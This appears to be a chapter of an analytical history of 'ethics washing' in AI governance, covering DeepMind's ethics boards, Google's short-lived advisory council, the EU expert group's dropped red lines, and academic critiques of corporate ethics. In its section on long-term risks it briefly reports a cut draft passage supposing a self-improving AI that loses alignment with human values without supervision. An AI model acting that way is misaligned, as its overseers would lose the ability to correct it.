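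In October 2017 DeepMind announced a research unit, Ethics & Society, to study topics such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, wrote that AI could do extraordinary good, but only "if held to the highest ethical standards". The news report *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) presented the unit as an effort to ease fears that AI would escape human control. Gizmodo wondered what the ethics board promised in 2014 had been doing for three and a half years.

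Quartz made what amounts to a charge of ethics washing almost eight months before the first known use of the term. It wrote that large technology companies had spent the past year making "a big show of commitment to ethics" and had produced little of value. As an example, it said that the Partnership on AI, an industry body that DeepMind had helped to found, had done little since May except retweet its board members. The accusation is clear, but the evidence is thin, because a quiet Twitter account doesn't prove that an organisation is idle. Quartz also had to delete a sentence from the article that had cast doubt on whether anyone reviewed the ethics of DeepMind's NHS work.

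The term "ethics washing" is slightly older than Google's AI Principles, which critics often mention when they discuss it. Google published the principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. They included a promise not to build AI for weapons, and Google's managers later described them as an ethical charter. Nobody outside the company could enforce them. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons.

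### Where the word came from

Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, made the earliest known use of "ethics washing" about technology at a Foundation for Information Policy Research conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Ben Wagner, who directed a privacy research centre at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, put "ethics-washing" in the subtitle of *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) and credited it to Marsden in a footnote. Wagner gives the point in the video at which Marsden uses the word, but doesn't claim that Marsden invented it or report what he meant by it.

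No earlier use has come to light, though one may well exist, because people often try a new word in speech before anyone writes it down. The safest conclusion is that critics of technology policy were using "ethics washing" by the end of May 2018. Critics of business already used "CSR-washing" for insincere claims of corporate social responsibility. In *CSR-Washing is Rare*, Pope and Wæraas (2015) wrote that such accusations had grown dramatically in recent decades, although they doubted that companies often succeed at CSR-washing.

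Wagner's other term, "ethics shopping", has a clearer source. He takes it from a 2018 statement on AI by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The Group blamed the danger of ethics shopping on "regulatory patchworks". If rules differ from place to place, a developer can look for the most convenient ones. Wagner extends the term to ethical frameworks, where a company can pick, from dozens of published codes, one it already complies with.

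Wagner uses "ethics washing" in his chapter without defining it. He defined it in April 2019, when a reporter asked him about the advisory council that Google had just set up and dissolved. In The Columbian, he described it as pretending to do ethical things while using ethics as a means to some other end, "like avoiding regulation". That has been the core of the charge in AI ever since. Wagner was concerned with privacy and human rights, and his chapter cites work on data protection and internet governance but never mentions superintelligence.

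### Ethics in place of law

Wagner describes a political situation in which everyone agrees that something must be done about technology, but few people can say what. Ethics is attractive in that situation because it looks like a concrete policy but commits nobody to very much. Governments that are unable or unwilling to regulate can point to it, and so can companies that would prefer not to be regulated. Wagner writes that "ethics" has become the new "industry self-regulation".

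He thinks this does harm in two ways. One is that a company can treat an ethical framework as a reason to ignore the law that the framework supposedly goes beyond. His example is a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly said how ethically the company behaved. She described its products as ethical too, and blamed the British government, rather than DeepMind, for the Royal Free hospital sharing the records without a legal basis.

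The other harm concerns rights, and here Wagner criticizes the European Commission. In 2018 the Commission said it would draft ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, also building on the European Group's statement. Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for people to apply the Charter. He also complains that the Group's principles cover some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, but leave out others, such as freedom of assembly, and add sustainability, which he considers unrelated.

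Wagner calls the result "potential fundamental rights". Suppose an employer's software rejects a woman's job application because of her sex. She can go to court if a law forbids this, but if there is only an ethics guideline telling employers to respect equality, she can only point out that the employer has ignored it. The Commission had threatened stricter regulation without specifying what would trigger it or what it would contain. Wagner expects that companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission acted. He therefore asks whether someone who cares about these rights should violate them repeatedly so that the Commission finally makes them binding.

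Wagner's point about rights is harder to accept if taken literally. A guideline does not repeal the Charter or the data protection law that already applied to the Royal Free, and a woman with a discrimination claim under existing law keeps it. The Charter also binds mainly public authorities, so creating many new duties for companies would still have required a new law. Wagner would probably agree, since he calls legislation urgently necessary. His argument works better as a political one, that guidelines take up time and goodwill that could have gone into a law.

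That political argument needs evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have acted sooner, but Wagner observes only that the ethics debate grew alongside resistance to regulation in general. He cites two proposals for an international body to decide who is responsible for cyberattacks. A Microsoft proposal gave states a comparatively minor role, and one from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, left them out. Both proposals show a preference for keeping governments at a distance, but not that anyone used ethics to do it. The Commission proposed a binding AI law in April 2021, so its guidelines did not replace legislation, although they could have delayed it.

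### Wagner's six criteria and DeepMind's board

Wagner does not want companies to give up on ethics. He distinguishes "thick" approaches, which deserve to be taken seriously, from "thin" ones, and sets six minimum criteria for the thick kind. He says DeepMind's efforts fail many of these criteria but does not go through them one by one. The ethics board from the 2014 deal is a good case to test against them because it is the best-known board of the period.

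1. *Early and regular engagement with all relevant stakeholders.* DeepMind said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and Hassabis mentioned lawyers and businesspeople. But experts are only some of the people with a stake in powerful AI. There is no sign that DeepMind consulted the public or the people who used Google's products, so the board meets this criterion partly at best.
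2. *A mechanism for external, independent oversight.* Wagner adds that this oversight need not be public, so the secrecy is not a failure in itself. One of Hodson's sources said, however, that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. That may have made it independent of Google, but hardly of DeepMind.
3. *Transparent procedures that show why the board took its decisions.* The board fails, because DeepMind disclosed neither decisions nor procedures.
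4. *A stable list of standards, with a plausible reason for choosing these values over others.* DeepMind published no such list for the board. The Review Agreement may contain one, but outsiders could not have held anyone to it.
5. *Ethics must not substitute for fundamental or human rights.* Nothing suggests that this board did so. Its subject was AGI, and the patient records were the business of the other panel.
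6. *A clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, especially where the two conflict.* DeepMind published none, although a contract drafted by senior barristers may well deal with the question.

Most of the failures come from the board's secrecy, so they don't show whether it was weak. If Hodson's source is right, the board had a power that very few company boards have, a contractual claim on technology that its owner would badly want. This power doesn't count under Wagner's list, because none of the six criteria expressly covers whether a board can stop anything. Larkfield's invented board, described earlier, could meet most of them and the company could still ignore its letter.

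DeepMind's health panel shows the same weakness, though it does much better on independence and openness because its members were named, could speak freely and planned to publish an annual statement. Someone who had worked with DeepMind Health defended this kind of arrangement in University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* as a way to go beyond legal compliance, not to avoid regulation. The intention may have been sincere, but the panel arrived after the records had moved. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, which took over Streams, and the panel ended. A list of criteria that doesn't cover how long a board will exist would miss that as well.

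### The evidence in Wagner's chapter

Wagner concedes early on that his description doesn't do justice to many advocates of ethical technology, who "think long and hard" about it. He objects to how companies and governments use ethics, and his objection can hold even if everyone on an ethics board is sincere. It still needs evidence about companies, though, and he offers only one anecdote.

DataEthics' *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation* quotes a version of the text that places the panel at the Conference on World Affairs in 2018. Wagner does not name the speaker or quote her words, so the reader depends on his summary. Even if the summary is exact, an employee's public defense of her employer does not show why it hired an ethics team. Her answer was also less outrageous than it sounds, because the hospital was a public body and the regulator had found that the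 hospital broke the law. It would still have been more honest to admit that DeepMind had received the records and hoped to earn money from the app.

Wagner's criticism of the Commission has better support, since he quotes its plan and anyone can check whether the plan makes sense. But the Commission is a public authority that can propose laws, which puts it in a very different position from a company that wants to escape regulation. The better-documented case in the chapter that introduced "ethics washing" in print is therefore about a regulator that put off regulating. The case against companies was plausible in 2018, but Wagner had not yet made it in detail.

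## Google's advisory council and the EU guidelines, spring 2019

Two much better-known cases followed in the spring of 2019. Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics on 26 March, and a European Commission expert group published its ethics guidelines on 8 April. Marsden and Wagner had already used the term "ethics washing" for AI in 2018, but a backlash in 2019 made it widely known. AI Myths' explainer *Ethics guidelines will save us* mistakenly credits that backlash with coining the term.

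### Google's council

Google called the body the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC. Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider some of the company's most complex challenges under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The members included Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy; William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; and Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information who also sat on the EU's expert group.

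Google already had its own staff doing this work. 9to5Google described a "responsible innovation team" that handled daily operations and first assessments. Above it were a group of senior experts and a council of executives, who handled "the most complex and difficult issues". The outside advisers would therefore advise on problems that Google's own executives would settle.

Two of the members drew objections almost at once. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, which made her a contentious choice after the employee protests of 2018. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that takes a hard line on immigration and has argued against legal protections for gay and transgender people. Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying the council was not the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of employees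 published an open letter calling for James's removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). By that afternoon 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The article suggested that Google may have picked James and Gibbens to placate its right-wing critics, but offered little support beyond a meeting between Google's chief executive and Donald Trump at about the same time.

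On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, apparently before it had met. In a note above Walker's post, Google said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

In their letter, the employees argued that James's views ran directly counter to the aim of putting justice before profit in AI, and they wanted people from vulnerable groups at the centre of decisions instead. Another employee complained on an internal message board that James did not deserve "a Google-legitimized platform". These critics feared the influence and respectability that a seat would give her. Their complaint was nearly the opposite of the ethics-washing charge that an ethics council is only for show.

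The journalist Karen Hao accused Google of ethics washing in MIT Technology Review's *In 2020, let’s stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019). She used the term for superficial promises made in place of genuine action, and called Google's council "the most acute example" because it had no power to veto questionable projects and a couple of its members were controversial. Only the lack of a veto bears on ethics washing, because how well a board's members are chosen doesn't determine how much power it has.

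Even the argument about the veto is incomplete, because Google never claimed that the council could stop anything, only that it would "inform our work". Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, ignored a letter from its board, but Google's council ended before it could write one. A critic can fairly say that Google advertised a weak body as part of responsible governance. Google also gave up very little by dropping the council, since it announced no change to any project in the note that ended it. But no one can show that Google disregarded any of the council's advice, so the case is weaker than its fame suggests.

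### The European expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines, then recommendations on policy and investment. One of its 52 members was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides dated 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society, and complained that only four members were philosophers. *No red lines*, a report by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, added the lobby associations to the companies and counted 26 members from industry. Metzinger's three figures already add up to 52, so he must have counted the lobbyists as academics or civil society. Twenty-six is exactly half the group, but Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a member in it, complained in *Laying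 down the law on AI* of an industry majority.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out to Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect present in the group three times. SAP had an employee in the group, it belonged to the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

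Industry's share of the seats may not have mattered much. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who had coordinated the group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group adopted its documents by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. She adds that any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but that all of them signed. Consensus does prevent a faction from adding a sentence that others reject, but it also makes it easier for a faction to get a sentence removed, because the other members have to decide whether keeping it is worth a failed agreement. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but industry held half the seats, so its members could have blocked a majority by voting together.

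### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they had a list that included the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, AI systems that operate in disguise, and research on autonomous weapons. Klöver and Fanta report that the industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" deleted throughout the document. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

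Pachl particularly blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The account of who removed the red lines therefore comes from people who lost the argument, but there is independent evidence that they were removed. Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the group's workshops, compared the December 2018 draft with an earlier, leaked one in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. The leaked draft contained "Red Lines for the application of AI", a list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the same place, the published draft had a list of "critical concerns", with a note that the members did not agree on how concerning they were.

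The change went further than the heading. AI HLEG's December draft, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, warns of an uncontrollable arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but adds that such weapons can also reduce collateral damage. Its passage on scoring is mostly about transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out. The draft is not entirely consistent, though, because a few pages earlier it says that governments should never systematically score citizens.

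Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the final text no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. This is too strong, since a passage Smuha quotes from the text says that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other considerations. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger's better complaint is that the text does not apply this to anything in particular. Without a red line against its product, a company that sells facial recognition to the police can agree that dignity is absolute and conclude that the product respects it.

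### Metzinger's charge

In slides from almost three weeks before the guidelines came out, Metzinger defines ethics washing as "organizing and cultivating ethical debates" to delay, postpone, avoid, deter or replace regulation. By this definition, a company that only wants to look good is not ethics washing. Metzinger doesn't credit anyone with the term, but he also defines "ethics shopping", using the same statement by the European Group on Ethics that Wagner had drawn on. Wagner's subtitle pairs the two terms, so Metzinger probably got them from him, directly or indirectly.

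The expert group had already faced the accusation. Smuha recalls that commenters complained that the December draft confused ethics with law, which at worst seemed to suggest ethics washing. She cites Wagner for the term's meaning, but the term may be hers rather than the commenters'. The group responded by appointing a small "legal task force" to review the text. It made "lawful" a separate requirement for trustworthy AI and repeated that the guidelines were not meant to replace present or future regulation. These changes addressed the complaint about wording, but not the suspicion that the guidelines would delay a law whatever the group intended.

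When the guidelines came out, Metzinger attacked them in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. The standfirst of the English version, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, calls them "a case of ethical white-washing". In the article, Metzinger accuses industry of organising ethical debates to buy time, distract the public and prevent or delay effective regulation. He gave Klöver and Fanta examples, including an AI ethics institute in Munich that Facebook was paying for and the guidelines that companies from Google to SAP had written for themselves.

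His other accusation concerns the Commission's strategy. In the excerpts that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted, he calls "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. He thinks the phrase is really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". The EU had said it would invest 20 billion euros. The final guidelines partly answer the point about trust by explaining that "trustworthy" also applies to the people and organisations around an AI system. Metzinger was kinder about the strategy in a 2021 interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre. He said the basic idea was exactly right and explained it as a selling point for Europe. If nobody could trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, people might prefer the European kind.

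He also thought the guidelines were the best in the world. In the Tagesspiegel article he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but said the United States and China had nothing comparable. He considered their grounding in European fundamental values excellent and their abstract principles at least acceptable, but thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Klöver and Fanta were impressed by how specific the guidelines were compared with earlier voluntary codes, citing, for example, a requirement to assess a technology's effect on fundamental rights before developing it.

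Metzinger could hold both opinions without contradiction, because a document can be better than its rivals and still be a poor substitute for a law. Good guidelines may even delay regulation longer than bad ones, because fewer people will demand a law if the guidelines look serious. But this makes his charge difficult to refute from the text alone, since critics could cite either a strong text or a weak one in support of it. To support the charge, he needed evidence that the guidelines had delayed regulation or that someone wanted them to.

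There is some evidence that work on ethics delayed work on law. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the proposals on regulation, and Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the delay. But the group broke off the discussion because of the Commission's timetable, which gave 52 people six months to write a first draft. If industry had hoped to keep binding rules off the agenda, it failed. On 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the group published recommendations that asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory audits and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

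Smuha thinks critics are wrong to blame the group for the guidelines being voluntary. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and expert groups cannot make law. This is a good defence of the members but not of the Commission, which had decided that ethics should come first. Smuha replies that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose legislation in her first 100 days. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI instead. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. It is unclear whether the Commission would have proposed its 2021 law sooner without the guidelines.

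Metzinger had his own interest in the outcome. He wanted universities to take over the debate, and his slides propose spending 12.5% of "the investment" on a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities. If he meant the 20 billion euros, that would be 2.5 billion. *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, by Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, says he represented the European University Association and its 850 universities in the expert group. Times Higher Education reported that at the association's conference in Paris that April, he warned that technology firms were funding academic research on ethics to create an illusion of action. The warning may well be right, but the universities he was addressing would receive public money under his proposal.

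### The section on long-term risks

Most accounts of the guidelines mention the deletion of the red lines but not that of a subsection in the December draft called "Potential longer-term concerns". The subsection gave three examples: AI that has subjective experiences, AI that reaches its own moral judgements and acts on them, and artificial general intelligence that keeps improving itself without supervision. According to a footnote, a self-improving AI of this kind might "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived self-improvement. This is very close to what Bostrom and MIRI worried about.

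The subsection said that all three possibilities seemed very distant and perhaps very improbable, and asked only that researchers try to reduce the uncertainty, because the harm could be so great. Even so, it opened with a warning that the members had found it "highly controversial" and had not agreed on it. The part about subjective experience reflects a long-standing concern of Metzinger's. In *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (2018), he had proposed a moratorium on attempts to create conscious machines, because they might suffer and would have nobody to represent their interests. He conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but did not think the group should ignore them.

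Only a footnote remained in the final version, saying that some members thought these could be examples of long-term risks, while many others considered that unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta attribute the cut to two ethicists rather than to industry. They write that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, whom they describe as an ethicist, had threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in. They are the only source for this threat, and they report no reply from either person. They had interviewed Metzinger and other members, so the story may have come from the people whose text was cut.

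Smuha does not name anyone, but her account probably comes closest to the case for the other side. She says that no other subject caused so much discussion, and that the members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting before the guidelines were adopted. They widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents were such risks. Often the split was not between industry and everyone else, and the public comments on the draft were similarly divided. Someone who considered self-improving AI a fantasy could reasonably refuse to sign a document that listed it as a concern, particularly a practical guide for people who build ordinary software.

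Losing Dignum and Floridi would also have been awkward. The draft took its five ethical principles from a project called AI4People, and both had co-written the paper that set them out.

The cut seems more likely to have come from disagreement among people who studied the ethics of AI about which dangers were real than from industry influence. Companies had much less to fear from this subsection than from the red lines, which could have ruled out products they were already selling. EUobserver did report that Floridi, like many other experts who advised the EU, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies, and Google announced his place on its council one week after the expert group's last drafting meeting. These ties are a fair reason to question his independence, but they are not evidence of why he objected to the subsection.

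### Häggström's endorsement

On 9 April, the day after the guidelines came out, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on existential risk, recommended Metzinger's article on his blog. Häggström (2019) discloses in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he and Metzinger had "collaborated a bit" on text for the guidelines towards the end of the group's work, and that none of it made the final version. He doesn't say what the text was about. The obvious guess is long-term risks, but he had commented on the whole draft in January, so it could have been something else. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and explicitly agreed with him about "ethical white-washing" and about industry using ethical debates to buy time.

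This is good evidence of contact between the critics of ethics washing and the existential-risk community. The two men had worked together, and one publicly endorsed the other's accusation three years before "safety-washing" had a written definition. Metzinger is hard to place in only one of the two groups. In a single article he accused industry of using ethics to delay regulation and complained that the guidelines ignored long-term risks. He also knew some of the literature on existential risk. In a later chapter, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, he recommends a policy paper from the Effective Altruism Foundation and cites the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's survey of projects to build artificial general intelligence. Either group could therefore have influenced the other.

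The contact does not establish that the safety-washing charge originated here. Häggström endorsed Metzinger's accusation, which was about companies that wanted to avoid regulation. He did not extend it to labs that claimed to be building AI safely, or to research presented as making AI safer. Establishing the link would require a later critic of those labs who cites him or Metzinger, or a later text in which Häggström extends the accusation himself. The post drew two comments, one about red lines and one thanking him for writing in English.

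## The academic dispute over ethics washing, 2019–2022

Metzinger mainly criticised industry's motives, saying it was organising ethical debates to buy time. Motives are hard to prove, and from 2019 academics developed arguments that mostly don't depend on them. Some argued that principles do not bind anyone unless somebody enforces them. Others argued that companies turn ethics into a managed internal process, or that corporate money shapes research on AI ethics. People later made similar arguments about AI safety. The argument about money comes closest to the research version of safety-washing, because it is a criticism of academic work rather than company boards.

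### Principles without enforcement

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that these documents converged on five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that agreement on high-level principles means little. The European expert group and others had settled on principles much like those of medical ethics, so he asks what makes such principles work in medicine and identifies four things that AI development lacks.

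Doctors share a common aim and owe their patients a duty backed by law. A company that builds AI owes its main duty to its shareholders and may never deal with the people whose lives its software affects. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals produced specific rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. Software engineers have only short and rather theoretical codes.

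The third thing AI developers lack is a tested way to get from a principle to a decision. Suppose a bank and its critics agree that lending software should be fair. The bank may mean that applicants with the same income and credit history should get the same answer, while its critics want the software to approve men and women at equal rates. If women in the area earn less on average, the software usually can't do both. Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing bodies and precedents for such conflicts, but AI developers mostly have to settle them alone. Mittelstadt therefore thinks the consensus on principles hides political disagreement.

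Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas the main professional associations for computing can do little more than expel a member, who can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis, covering professions in general, which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

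Mittelstadt's argument is stronger than Wagner's anecdote about the conference panel because it applies to sincere companies too. A developer gives up nothing by signing a code, and its reputation improves immediately, whatever its intentions. For the same reason, the argument doesn't show that any particular company is ethics washing. Medicine developed its rules over centuries and after some terrible scandals, so developers in a young field without such rules are not necessarily acting in bad faith. Mittelstadt says only that the suspicion of industry codes is "difficult to dismiss". His remedies include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and giving outside researchers access to commercial development.

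*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts Mittelstadt's point that companies lack proven methods for applying vague principles, but proposes a more immediate use for them. Internal auditors would check each product against the company's own declared principles before release, so if a company had promised fairness, its product could at least be tested for it. The obvious weakness is that the auditors would work for the company. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper with others, led Google's Ethical AI team at the time.

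### Ethics as a job inside the company

Large technology companies had already begun to hire people to take charge of ethics. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call them "ethics owners", because companies often say that someone "owns" a project they are responsible for. The paper draws on interviews with 17 people who had this role or had made ethics a personal mission. All had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California.

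Nearly all the interviewees said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Critics often objected to how the industry worked, but the ethics owners had to answer them in ways the industry would accept. Metcalf and colleagues identify three assumptions that limited these answers. One is that technology companies hire the best people, who can therefore judge the ethics of their own products. Another is that social problems have technical solutions, which leads to checklists and software that measures bias. The last is that a company can pursue ethics only as far as the market allows. One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money".

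The paper describes two ways this can go wrong. The first comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers and managers at NASA had followed their risk procedures responsibly, but they kept redefining signs of trouble as acceptable until the shuttle was lost. A company could likewise learn through ethics reviews to accept each new harm as a tolerable risk. The second is that companies copy one another. They react to the same public scandals but rarely hear about products a rival quietly decided not to launch, so they end up with the same blind spots.

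Metcalf and colleagues' charge is closer to decoupling than to deceit, with companies adding an ethics role but leaving their activities much as they were. They see no reason to doubt that people in these companies want to do good, and they describe ethics owners who criticise their own industry on company time. The evidence for decoupling is limited, because seventeen interviews can show how people in these jobs understand them, but not whether the products got better or worse. Outsiders will also tend to see the failures, since an ethics owner who stops a harmful product may leave no public trace.

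In the paper, a management consultant tells the researchers that companies' displays of concern can look like "ethics-washing". By the summer of 2019, then, people who worked on ethics in the industry were using the term. The researchers explain it by comparing it to greenwashing and do not cite Wagner.

### Who pays for the research

Metzinger had already warned universities about corporate funding of ethics research. In December 2019 The Intercept published *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, an inside account by Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student at MIT. Ochigame had worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and left in August 2019 after Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ito's lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran a $27 million fund for work on AI ethics, with most of the money coming from the technology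 investors Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as disclosed in the essay.

Ochigame distinguishes three ways governments can treat a controversial technology: leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that don't hurt profits much, or restrict and even ban it. Companies can accept either of the first two. San Francisco and several other cities banned some uses of facial recognition in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Ochigame's account improves on Metzinger's definition of ethics washing, which covers only attempts to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Under Ochigame's account, a company might welcome a law and still be using ethics to prevent a stricter one. Research on how to make facial recognition fairer supports the milder law, even if the researcher has no opinion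 about either law.

The essay's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, an industry body. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California law that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether. They objected that the draft treated the matter as a technical problem that better data could solve, and they urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito privately agreed with some of this, writing to a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but he stayed in it. Ochigame reports that Ito and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed in a meeting how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had started with nobler intentions. Neither man responded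 to The Intercept's requests for comment.

The messages are unusually good evidence because they show that an insider shared the critics' suspicion. But the jail case is an odd choice for proving corporate self-interest, since, as Ochigame points out, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold this kind of software. They may have cared about the precedent for facial recognition, which several of them did sell, but nobody says so in the essay's messages. Ochigame's broadest claim, that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field, also goes too far. Ochigame traces research on algorithmic fairness back to at least 2012 and concedes that some of the newer work is useful and nuanced. The essay's lasting contribution was to treat academic research as part of the washing. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted it in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection on the subject.

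In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how far large technology companies' funding reached into academia. They compared these companies to the tobacco industry, which from 1954 paid for research through a seemingly impartial council. The council funded a good deal of sound science, most of it unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of cigarettes, and the tobacco companies cited the grants in court as proof of their social responsibility. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit friendly scientists.

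The Abdallas looked at the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They counted 14 companies as "Big Tech" and checked whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from one of them, been funded by one as a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, or worked for one, even as an intern. Of the 267 professors, 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. The Abdallas could establish the financial history of 33 of these, and 32 had some tie to Big Tech.

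The 97% figure leaves out 16 professors who had not published enough information. If none of them had ties, the share would be 65%, and if all of them did, it would be 98%. Thirteen of the 32 professors with ties had no direct grant or award and were counted only because of a past job or early funding. Among all the computer scientists with known histories, 84% had some tie, so the ethics group had only about four more people with ties than one would expect. The share with direct grants or awards was 58% both among those who wrote about ethics and among those who worked on AI of any kind. The companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than ethicists in particular. The Abdallas included the AI group because they suspected this might be part of the explanation.

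A conflict of interest still matters more for someone who judges a company's products than for someone who designs a faster chip. The Abdallas also found that Big Tech had sponsored the main conference on fairness in computing every year. Of 17 opinion papers on the social effects of AI in Nature and Science, ten had at least one author with a financial connection to Big Tech at some point. But the study doesn't compare what funded and unfunded researchers wrote, so it can't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release their documents. The Abdallas say they cannot prove any such intention here, but argue that the incentives distort research regardless. They are careful to make only the weakest version of the washing charge described earlier.

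Some of the critics would count as compromised by the same test. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and part of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. Metcalf and colleagues worked at Data & Society, a research institute that danah boyd founded and that, according to Ochigame, started with a Microsoft grant. They still criticized the industry sharply. This is a good reason not to dismiss a paper because of who paid its author, though it doesn't refute the argument about incentives, which concerns a whole field.

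Ochigame's argument resembles Hoffman's complaint in 2017 that OpenAI would draw people away from the harder part of AI safety. Neither Ochigame nor the Abdallas mention Hoffman. The Abdallas did include OpenAI in their list of Big Tech companies, in last place after the Canadian start-up Element AI, and saw it as one more company with an interest in the ethics debate.

### Google dismisses its ethics researchers

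Academics outside Google could only infer how it treated inconvenient research until a public dispute in December 2020. Gebru and several co-authors had written a paper on the risks of large language models (AI that produces text), including the energy they consume and the biases they absorb from their training data. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if it refused, she would discuss a date for leaving.

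Google said this was a resignation, which it had accepted. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told employees that the authors had submitted the paper only a day before its deadline, which left no time for the usual review. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making such models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her after she criticised its approach to minority hiring and the biases in AI systems.

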